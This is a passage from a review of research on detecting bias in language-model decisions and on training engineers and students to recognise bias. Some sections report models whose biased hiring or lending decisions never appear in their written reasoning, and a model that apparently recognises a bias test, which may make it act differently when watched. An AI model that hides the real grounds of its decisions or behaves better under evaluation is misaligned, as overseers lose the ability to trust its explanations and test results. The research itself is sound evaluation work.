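In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One answer called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, while the other concluded that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Across all pairs in which religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's answers cited religion.

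Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A gap between men and women with the same finances is hard to justify. A preference for proficient English might be reasonable for some jobs, but it is harder to defend in lending, where it could also put immigrants at a disadvantage. The method lists shifts that may be unfair, and somebody still has to judge each one.

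A model with an empty cell may still be biased, because the method filters out any bias that appears openly in the model's answers. Applicants are no better off when a bias is open than when it is hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in admissions, largely because its answers often discuss applicants' backgrounds openly. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

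To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes. When they told it to hide this from its reasoning, the method found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right each time. They repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B and found a gender bias in every run. Less reassuringly, the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported biases, even though these had passed a stricter test.

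Automatic editing can also create unlikely combinations of traits. In one version of the religion example, the applicant, Miguel Garcia, belonged to a Hindu organisation. Such people exist, but a model might react to the unusual combination instead of the religion. The quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, but the researchers acknowledge that some faulty pairs probably remained.

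### How realistic prompts change the result

In earlier paired-input tests, telling the model not to discriminate had seemed an easy remedy. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this works with prompts more like those an employer would write. They took real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and tried four instructions against bias.

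With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, despite the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

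When the researchers asked these three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding one sentence about being selective.

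Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what Kline and his coauthors found among employers. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps remained after they removed those phrases, and nobody has established the cause. The gaps are not harmless compensation for discrimination elsewhere, because the candidates who lose interviews are not the employers who discriminated. Favouring candidates by race or sex is also disparate treatment under American law, whichever group benefits.

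The models' bias was not visible in their reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped on 63 CVs. The researchers found no case in which it cited race or gender as a factor in its reasoning. Reviewers reading the explanations would have seen only ordinary remarks about qualifications.

Removing names from CVs may not prevent racial bias. In one experiment, researchers added membership of a university alumni network to anonymised CVs. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. A university can also indicate prestige and region, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

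Better evidence comes from a repair that Karvonen and Marks made inside the open models. They compared the models' internal activity for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find the direction in which it differed. They then shifted each candidate's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This kept every gap below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also reduced the preference for the Black colleges, although they had found the direction using other data. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A company that rents a closed model can't make this repair because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

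Even these prompts lacked a detailed job description, which nearly every real employer would supply. The best test for an employer uses its own prompt, job descriptions and selection threshold, and the employer should repeat the test whenever it changes any of them.

### Models that act

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A model could give fair answers but still act unfairly, or a small bias could grow over several steps. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *AgentFairBench*, using decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage.

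The researchers wrote 24 invented profiles for hiring and 12 for each of the other two subjects. Each profile appeared under six names, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The instructions asked the model to decide at once, to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information before deciding. The researchers also tested a longer prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. Four models made a total of 7,909 decisions: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, all from one company, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

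After correction for multiple tests, the scores differed significantly between names in four of 34 combinations of model, subject and instructions. All four were in hiring, and in each the white men's names had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one of these combinations, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the white men and 64.6% of the Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 profiles, so this figure is little more than a reason to run a larger one.

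The gaps didn't grow steadily as the instructions became more like those for an agent. But every decision was a single response, and the models never carried anything out. Requests for more information went unanswered, and the models decided anyway. The study therefore shows little about agents that search files, send messages or pass work to each other, and it was too small to rule out amplification even in its own setting.

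Its most useful result is a correction to how noise was handled. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile. They divided it by the typical difference between two runs of the same input, got about 2.4, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average further apart than two random scores, 2.25 times as far if the noise follows a bell curve, so almost the whole result was an artefact. The correct comparison is with the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs of the same input.

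Names are also an imperfect signal because they suggest social class as well as race, and the researchers' check confirmed that the two were correlated. The study used only five names per group, too few to fully separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to particular names.

### The length of a model's reasoning

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to try to measure people's automatic associations. People sort words and faces into categories by pressing keys, and they tend to respond faster when a pairing matches a common association, such as men with careers, than when it contradicts one. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the test for models that write out their reasoning. They counted the tokens (words and parts of words) that a model produced instead of measuring response time.

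In one test, each prompt told the model either to assign men to "career" and women to "family" or to do the reverse, and then asked it to classify a name such as Steve. The researchers used ten such tests, including ones on race and age, and 20 different wordings. They sent 12,920 requests to each of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B on their own computers.

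On average, o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction contradicted the association. The difference was significant in nine of its ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller difference, which was significant in eight of its tests.

This extra reasoning may not matter much to people who use these models. All five models also wrote more when they had to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. Longer reasoning may simply mean that an instruction goes against a familiar pattern in the training text, without leading to a worse decision for anyone. Lee and Lai did not test whether longer reasoning is linked to unfair decisions, but they cite work by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, who found a link between unfair decisions and results on a test based on the models' answers.

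In that test, a model assigns words to one of two names. The score adds the share of "career" words it gives to the man's name to the share of "home" words it gives to the woman's name, then subtracts 1. If the shares are 7 of 8 and 6 of 8, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 0 means no overall association, and 1 means the model assigned every word according to the stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the test with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases, so engineers should test a model with the reasoning setting they plan to use.

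Unlike the other models in Lee and Lai's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more in the race and gender tests when the instruction matched the stereotype. The term "IAT" appeared in 16% of its reasoning, but only seven times in DeepSeek-R1's. A model that recognises a bias test may behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary user, so a good result could be misleading. Recognition doesn't fully explain Claude's results, though, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often under the counter-stereotypical instructions, where it wrote less.

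Claude refused 21% of the requests. Most of its refusals were for stereotypical pairings, while 85% of o3-mini's were for counter-stereotypical ones. The researchers left refusals out of their main analysis because refusals are much longer than other answers. Engineers who do the same should report refusals separately, since a model that refuses one group's requests more often is treating people unequally.

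### Unequal help where no decision is made

People ask chatbots for advice, and a model can give one group worse advice than another. This can happen without the model accepting or rejecting anyone, as is the case in most conversations with a chatbot. Models that process speech directly add to the risk because the audio includes the user's accent.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how helpful language models were to speakers with different accents. A language model rated 2,880 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the ratings showed no significant overall difference between accents. But most answers got a 3, which left little room for differences to appear. In direct comparisons between two answers, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to every other accent. In comparisons of respectfulness, 88% were ties. The models were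 equally polite to everyone, so a test for rude or insulting language would have found almost nothing.

A test that covers only hiring decisions could also miss accent bias. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real speakers and open-ended tasks. In a collection of 24 speakers, the average score for accent bias was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The sample is small, but the models ranked similarly on a second collection of recordings (rank correlation 0.76).

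Written language can reveal a user's background too. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate English dialects with stereotypes. Dunham's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. A plainer reply isn't necessarily worse, and some users may want a chatbot to match their style. The difference matters more when the user asks for a job application or a report, because other people will judge the result.

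For tasks without an accept-or-reject decision, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest keeping the paired inputs but measuring something else, such as a rating of the response's quality. The engineer has to choose a measurement that captures what users need. For medical advice, for example, accuracy and completeness matter more than tone.

Comparing paired prompts doesn't help when the prompts contain no sign of any group. Walsh and her colleagues asked six models to continue a story that begins with an animal saying, "I must go to the river", or naming one of three other places instead. According to UW News, 57% of the characters in 23,800 responses were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male, while Olmo 3 made 85% neutral.

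The only way to find this pattern is to count what the models write and compare it with a standard. The training text is a poor standard because children's books already favour male animals, as did the 1,300 people who completed similar stories for an earlier project. Walsh suspects that the companies chose neutral wording to avoid gender bias. If so, a test that counted only male characters would have shown an improvement even though female characters had almost disappeared.

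## What engineers notice and miss

These tests help only if someone decides to run them and can interpret the results. Most of the evidence on whether engineers do so comes from interviews and surveys. In one study, researchers instead gave about 400 engineers the same task and measured the bias in what they built.

### What practitioners report

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI software, across 23 countries. The interviewees tended at first to confuse fairness with accuracy, though they later discussed data quality, sensitive attributes and accountability. The confusion matters because an accurate program can still be biased, as the employer's cutoff of 60 was.

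The interviewees knew some remedies. They balanced, cleaned and added to their data, but inconsistently, and they often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. Vague requirements make fairness easier to put off. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A developer can't test that requirement, and taken literally it would stop the lender from considering anyone's income.

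*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) collects warning signs that practitioners had seen in their own projects. One is relying on overall performance figures, which hide differences between groups. Another is testing a model on data that closely resemble its training data, which one interviewee dismissed as "memorization". Practitioners also said teams often postponed or overlooked fairness testing, particularly in organisations without a policy on it.

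*Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (2024) reports that professionals who detect bias often do so because the results differ sharply from what they expect in the real world. This works for glaring failures but works badly when the engineer's expectations contain the same bias as the model. For example, someone who expects most good programmers to be men won't be surprised by a model that picks mostly men.

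Engineers can't describe a bias they never noticed, so interviews can't reveal what they overlook. People who agree to be interviewed about fairness probably think about it more than their colleagues do.

Practitioners also disagree about what causes bias. In the survey *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023), 44% of respondents named more diverse datasets as the main remedy. Others focused on the people who write the software. One wrote that algorithms fully reflect their developers' actions, and another wanted more Black developers, including in leadership.

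### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the programmers. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 people outside the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

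The data came from an OECD survey in which adults take a standardised numeracy test. The researchers therefore knew the real scores of all 20,000 people, including those an employer would have rejected. A test score is also a more objective label than a manager's opinion.

About 80% of the engineers were students at a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the task was one of their graded homework assignments. The others were freelancers whom the researchers hired online. The students had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and the freelancers 3.9. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

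| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed against women | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed against women | A non-technical reminder about possible bias |
| Guidance | Skewed against women | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), calls the skewed data a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. For example, if half of all women do well on the test, but the sample contains ten women who did well and 40 who did badly, a program trained on it will learn that only 20% of women are good at mathematics. An engineer who knows the true share can count each of the ten women who did well four times to bring the figure back to 50%, or generate artificial examples that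 resemble them. The paper given to the guidance group covered corrections of this general kind.

The researchers also varied the rewards. Within each group, some students needed a higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for doing well. The freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers measured everyone's accuracy on a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the skew would score higher. Engineers at a company may not have that incentive. If they test a model on data with the same skew as its training data, correcting the skew can make the model look worse.

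The researchers measured bias with a paired-input test that changed only a candidate's gender. The programs received gender as a feature, so the test didn't need names to signal it. An engineer could pass this test by deleting the gender column, but the researchers could catch any bias that remained through proxies by comparing the predictions with the real scores.

### What helped

Cowgill and colleagues found that better data helped most, and concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Their four-page summary of the results doesn't give the size of the gap between men and women in any group. The only effect it quantifies is that a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers working harder.

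Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards. Two-thirds of the reduction in bias from better data came from the data themselves and one-third from the extra effort. The researchers suggest that engineers put in more hours because an hour of work achieves more when the data are good. A company that finds bias in a model and tells its engineers to try harder with the same data should therefore expect a modest improvement.

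The finding that bias came mostly from the data depends partly on the study's design. The researchers chose how skewed the data would be, and a milder skew would presumably have made the data look less important. They also fixed the label and supplied the features, so the engineers had fewer chances to introduce bias themselves. In ordinary work, engineers often choose the data and the label, and a programmer's poor choice then shows up as biased data.

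The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of predictions into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how widely the predictions spread around their average. If a woman's real score is 270 and five engineers' programs predict 230, 240, 250, 260 and 270, the average prediction is 250, which is 20 too low. The average squared error is 600, of which 400 comes from bias and 200 from variance.

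Now suppose a reminder makes the engineers more careful, and their programs predict 245, 250, 250, 250 and 255. The variance falls to 10, and the average squared error falls by almost a third, to 410. But the average prediction is still 20 points too low. A manager who judged the reminder by accuracy alone might well think it had removed the bias.

This result suggests that lack of awareness wasn't the main obstacle. A warning that data may be biased doesn't show an engineer which way the data are skewed or how to correct them.

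The technical guidance was supposed to fill that gap. Engineers who understood it did reduce bias, but most didn't follow the advice and ended up with worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the guidance works as long as people understand it, or how much the guidance itself helped or hurt. The researchers assigned the paper at random, but they couldn't assign the ability to understand it, and those who understood it may have been better engineers to begin with. Those who disregarded it may have been weaker than average, which would make their programs look bad next to those of the whole reminder group.

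### Whether it matters who the engineers are

The engineers also took an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers, the kind of test that Lee and Lai later adapted for language models. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased programs.

This result is reasonably informative about women, who made up 29% of the engineers, or about 116 people. It provides little evidence about some minorities, because only about 5% of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino. That is about five in each of the four groups, so few that the researchers could have missed a substantial difference.

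The engineers' gender did matter in another way. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same errors as each other, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's. The arithmetic is simple if both programs have errors with the same variance V and the correlation between their errors is r:

variance of the averaged error = V × (1 + r) / 2

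If the correlation between two programs' errors is 0.8, averaging their predictions leaves 90% of the error variance, and if it is 0.4, averaging leaves 70%. Averaging can't remove an error that both programs share, though. If each underrates women by 20 points, so does their average. The finding therefore suggests that mixed teams can make more accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that their predictions are less biased. The teams were also hypothetical, because the researchers combined programs that people had written separately. Colleagues working together might correct each other's mistakes or adopt them.

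VentureBeat (2020) first reported the study under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected the headline and the text, saying it had misinterpreted the findings, but the article's web address still contains the original wording. Even the corrected version discusses possible causes of a "gender disparity", such as the pressure on women in computer science to be perfect, although the researchers had found no such disparity in bias.

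We Count preserves another headline for the same article, *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key in Reducing Algorithmic Bias*. This headline is closer to the results but still misdescribes a gain in accuracy as a reduction in bias.

*Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, Klein's (2020) account of a talk by Cowgill, is also unclear on this point. Klein writes that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcomes, because data, effort and incentives reinforce each other. But the experiment linked the data to how hard the engineers worked, and a programmer who puts in fewer hours isn't necessarily prejudiced.

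Diversity may still matter for finding bias. The engineers all had the same assignment, so the experiment couldn't test whether a more varied team would ask different questions at the start, such as which groups to compare or whether the label is fair.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

This experiment randomly assigned engineers to four groups under different conditions and then checked their programs against the truth, which few experiments on this subject have done. Its comparison between the groups is therefore much better evidence than any interview. The researchers registered their design publicly, but not until 20 May 2019, 17 days after the trial's start date.

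The main doubt is whether the results apply to experienced engineers. The researchers registered a plan to recruit 200 freelancers but recruited only 60, or about 15 for each group. Homework also differs from a job because a student works alone for a grade, while an engineer at a company has colleagues, reviewers and customers who may notice a problem or discourage anyone from raising it.

The task also covered only one kind of fault, a skewed sample. The experiment doesn't show whether engineers would notice that a label is biased or that it measures the wrong thing, as medical cost did when hospitals used it to find their sickest patients. These faults may be harder to see, since a larger or more representative sample doesn't remove them.

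The engineers did this work in 2019, before language models could write a whole pipeline. An engineer who now asks a model for the code may spend less time looking at the data, but the model might also apply a technical correction that most of these engineers didn't. The results on reminders may not carry over to language models, whose responses to such instructions varied widely in the tests by Bui and colleagues.

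Cowgill's CV from May (2026) lists the study only as a 2020 conference paper, with no journal version and no repeat of the experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, has a chapter on the sources of AI bias and what managers can do about them. For now, the finding on data deserves more confidence than the findings on guidance or on the engineers' backgrounds, which come from smaller or less comparable groups.

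### Finding a bias without understanding the measure

People other than engineers also have to notice bias. Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard called FairAware and tried it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers to find out whether people without technical training can use fairness measures.

The dashboard showed the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to candidates. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency so that they could check people's answers. For each group of candidates, the dashboard displayed four measures, including the impact ratio and a version of counterfactual fairness. It also combined the measures into an overall fairness score, with weights that the user could change.

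When asked to choose an attribute and name the group that experienced the most bias, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have written "female". The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the others gave answers too vague to count.

Participants took a test of how well they understood the dashboard and its measures, both before and after using it. Neither score predicted who would find the disadvantaged group, and the median rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Of the factors the researchers compared, only time spent on the tasks was a significant predictor. That doesn't prove that more time would help everyone, since the people who spent longer may have been more interested.

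People could succeed without understanding because finding a disadvantaged group was mostly a matter of reading the dashboard's home page, which displayed the three groups with the worst scores and used traffic-light colours. Explaining the cause of a bias was harder. The dashboard had a page for this that showed how the attributes were related, but only ten of the 70 participants used it when they had to look for a cause.

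People also judged their own understanding poorly. Those who said they were familiar with fairness measures felt more confident (a correlation of 0.51) but scored only slightly better on the test (0.20, not statistically significant). The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers, despite their professional experience.

The test scores may understate how well participants understood the measures. Questions involving the dashboard's own overall score accounted for 72% of the marks, while questions directly about the measures' definitions accounted for 16%. A participant who understood the impact ratio could still lose marks for not understanding how the dashboard combined it with three other numbers.

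Specialists can misinterpret the measures too. Verheyden and colleagues write that people are mistaken to believe a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair, and that it indicates the opposite. But by their own definition, a low ratio is the warning sign.

The researchers suggest adding short questions to such tools, such as whether the fairness score would go up or down if one group's results got worse. An engineering team could ask similar questions before a meeting about a bias report. A dashboard that highlights the worst group may be enough to start an investigation, but people need to know what the numbers mean to choose between measures or decide on a fix.

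### Bias in algorithms and bias in people

Noticing that an algorithm is biased isn't enough for a company to decide whether to stop using it, because the people who would replace it may be biased too. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested how managers deal with this by randomly showing business decision-makers different arguments about fairness in AI.

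Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon the AI in favour of manual review, and to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. They did so even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities, and when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer. Arguments that compared the AI with the existing way of making decisions had the opposite effect.

One interpretation is that people notice bias more readily in an algorithm than in human decisions, including their own, unless somebody prompts them to compare the two. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a manager who knows that people are biased might still expect more trouble over a biased machine.

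Human review is a doubtful remedy, as the doctors' decisions in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues showed. Engineers who report a gap in a model's decisions can make the choice between the model and human decision-makers clearer by comparing it with the gap in the human decisions the model would replace.

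## Training engineers to recognise bias

Many people who build models have had little training in finding bias. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 researchers who work on machine learning for public health in the Netherlands. About 70% reported little or no opportunity to learn about fairness, and none mentioned training by their own organisation as a way of keeping up with the subject.

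Some courses try to change engineers' attitudes, while others let them practise finding faults. Most evaluations only ask participants about themselves. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that few studies have observed students applying what they learned about ethics in realistic situations. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for such observation. When Verheyden and colleagues tested their fairness dashboard, how well people felt they understood it correlated at only 0.26 with how well they scored.

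### Awareness and implicit-bias sessions

An awareness session typically covers how stereotypes influence judgement and includes examples of biased systems. Participants may also take an Implicit Association Test to learn about their own associations. Organisers hope that engineers who know about bias will watch for it in their work.

Training that lowers engineers' implicit-bias scores might make no difference to the software they write. In an experiment by Cowgill and his coauthors, there was no sign that engineers with low scores wrote less biased programs. A reminder about bias made engineers' programs more accurate but did little to reduce their bias.

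Better timing may make training more effective. Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a large field experiment at a global telecommunications and engineering firm, reported in *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*. They suggest that diversity training often fails because it takes place long before any important decision and doesn't address the specific behaviour the organisation wants to change. When the firm used training designed to change behaviour, it shortlisted more women and more foreign applicants than under its usual practice, and hired more foreign applicants.

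This is stronger evidence than a survey because it concerns real decisions. But the people involved were choosing employees, not building models, and a longer list of women doesn't show that they had become better at judging candidates. The main lesson for engineers is that timing matters, so a session on biased labels is likely to be most useful in the week they choose a label.

Other workshops deal with errors in engineers' own reasoning. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) tested one on students and on practising software architects, who decide how the parts of a large program fit together. Afterwards, participants showed significantly less optimism bias and less anchoring, which means sticking too closely to a first idea. The practitioners improved more than the students, so testing a course only on students may underestimate its effect. The workshop didn't cover unfairness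 to groups. It might help an engineer who would otherwise accept the first label available, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Ethics modules inside technical courses

Many universities now teach ethics in one or two sessions of an ordinary computing course. *Embedded EthiCS* describes how Harvard began doing this in 2017, after teachers noticed that even committed students quickly lost sight of ethics while working on a technical problem. A philosopher designs the sessions with the course's teacher. In the machine-learning course, students discussed theories of discrimination and the dispute over COMPAS. They then designed a hiring algorithm with less disparate impact and defended their choices.

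Teaching ethical questions alongside technical material is meant to help students connect the two at work. Harvard evaluated its pilot of this approach with student surveys. More than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting, but that doesn't measure what they learned.

*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2023) describes a more careful study, conducted at Northeastern University in autumn 2021 with hypotheses registered in advance. The values analysis modules took up at most two class sessions in each of five courses. In one session of the AI course, students heard a 15-minute lecture on where bias comes from, then spent 45 minutes in small groups diagnosing possible bias in systems such as face recognition and a tool for screening families.

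Of the 416 students enrolled, 189 provided valid surveys both before and after the module. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
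| Designers need to work with experts from a range of fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling here, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement was a check on the survey, because a module can't change how sure students were before they came to university. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as for the statement about moral implications. Only the changes for the first and third statements remained significant when compared with this rise. The study also had no untrained group, so something else during the semester could have caused part of the change.

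Afterwards, students gave an average rating of 4.13 to the statement that the module had improved their ability to notice ethical implications. They gave only 2.58 to the statement that it had improved their programming, so they weren't agreeing with everything. But the study didn't test whether they noticed more ethical implications.

The University of Toronto has followed its students for longer. Its ethics programme grew from 400 students to more than 8,000 course enrolments a year, according to the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. In an early study of two modules in one course, students became more interested in ethics and more confident about raising ethical issues. Abdalla and colleagues report that, in a later study, these self-ratings fell between semesters and a new module restored them. Several modules in the same semester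 didn't raise confidence further. In *Publications and Presentations*, the programme, called the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, concludes that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough. That conclusion applies to attitudes and confidence, and learning to find faults might take more practice.

In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) then examined whether Toronto students on industrial or research placements learned more about ethics on their own, were better at recognising ethical issues at work, and reported that the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The results suggested that modules can have these benefits, although the researchers wanted further assessment. Horton was less cautious in the university's article, saying there was evidence that students were better able to identify ethical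 issues in their work.

Work is the right place to look for an effect of training, but students can't report the problems they overlooked, and some may never have encountered a biased system. The study also covers ethical issues in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about bias.

*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) surveyed a wider group and has a similar weakness. People who had taken a computing ethics course rated their own effectiveness higher than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for demographics and student status, but people who choose such a course may have felt more effective to begin with.

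### Case studies and role play

A case study lets students examine one biased system in detail. *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* (Haughey, Mann and Oca, 2026), presented to the American Society for Engineering Education, describes a class on Amazon's CV-screening tool. After a lecture, students at Duke University worked in pairs with invented CVs. They trained a hiring model, saw that it was biased against women, and tried several ways of correcting it. The exercise could help because students watch a model become biased even though nobody wrote a biased rule.

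Sixteen students from an ethics course and 21 from a machine-learning course rated 13 statements from 1 to 5 before and after the single session. The researchers report a 68.2% gain in recognising bias, using this formula for the average ratings:

gain = (after − before) / (5 − before)

The 68.2% figure comes from students' agreement with one statement, "I understand what bias in machine learning means". Their average rating rose from 3.3 to 4.5, about two-thirds of the way from the original rating to the top of the scale. Agreement that they could evaluate whether a model is biased rose from 2.57 to 3.80. Both are self-ratings and don't measure whether students found more faults. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the researchers say that only longer studies can show whether the gains carry over to students' careers.

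Students can also become more confident in false beliefs. One wrote that "you can't eliminate bias without sacrificing accuracy". This is often true, but the employer in the cutoff example could have removed the bias and every error at once. The case study also attributes the hiring model's bias to the shortage of women in the data, although a shortage alone doesn't make a model score women lower. A short test with right and wrong answers would reveal such misunderstandings, which can look like progress in a confidence survey.

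Role play is meant to make students think about who a technology could harm. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 45 undergraduates discuss a technology with one another and with language models that represented different ethical outlooks, while another model moderated. In about 75 minutes, the groups listed the people the technology would affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, identified the main problems and proposed solutions. The researchers found that the exercise increased the students' ethical sensitivity.

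This kind of exercise could help engineers decide which groups to compare, and it takes less of a teacher's time than ordinary role play. But an engineer who realises that a hiring tool might harm older applicants still needs to know how to check whether it does.

### Labelling exercises

Students usually receive data that somebody else has labelled, which makes it easy to treat the labels as facts. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, had students make the labels themselves. At Fontys University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands and the IT University of Copenhagen, small groups rated photographs of skin lesions as having no hair, some or a lot. Hair can cause a model to misclassify a lesion. The members of each group all labelled the same images, at least 100, so that they could see where they disagreed.

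The researchers surveyed 43 students, 30 from Fontys and 13 from Copenhagen. In the survey, 45.2% said their understanding of bias in models had been good or full before the exercise, and 78.6% said it was good or full afterwards. Students gave both ratings after the exercise, so they had to recall their earlier understanding, and some had taken the course the year before. Students who believe the exercise was useful may underestimate how much they knew before it.

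The labels themselves provide better evidence. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if students agree 75% of the time and would agree 35% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. That was also the average across the 23 groups, which indicates moderate agreement. One group at Fontys reached only 0.27. Although students there calculated kappa as part of the assignment, most students in the survey overestimated their agreement and said their group's labels were consistent.

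Many students wanted clearer instructions to reduce disagreement. The researchers took this as a sign that the students hadn't accepted that several labels can be reasonable. That is a little harsh, since vague instructions do cause avoidable errors. A more important limitation of the exercise is that subjective labels aren't necessarily biased against a group. Teachers could also cover bias by asking students to check whether they disagree more about hair on darker skin than on lighter skin.

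### Audits of real and planted faults

In a supervised audit, students test a working system with a teacher's help. *A Module for Introducing Ethics in AI* (Soni and Thomason, 2020) describes an audit by 12 first-year students at Swarthmore College, half of whom had no background in computer science. They examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The students measured whether women's names were closer to words about family and men's names closer to words about careers. They could compare embeddings learned from Wikipedia, Twitter and the web, and in additional exercises they designed a test for another bias.

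Students rated the audit 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness on average, the highest rating of any assignment in the course. It lets them practise measuring a bias they suspect, which they can't do in a lecture. Soni and Thomason acknowledge that it is "a very specific tool for a very specific model". The assignment also tells students roughly what to look for, while engineers at work have to decide that for themselves.

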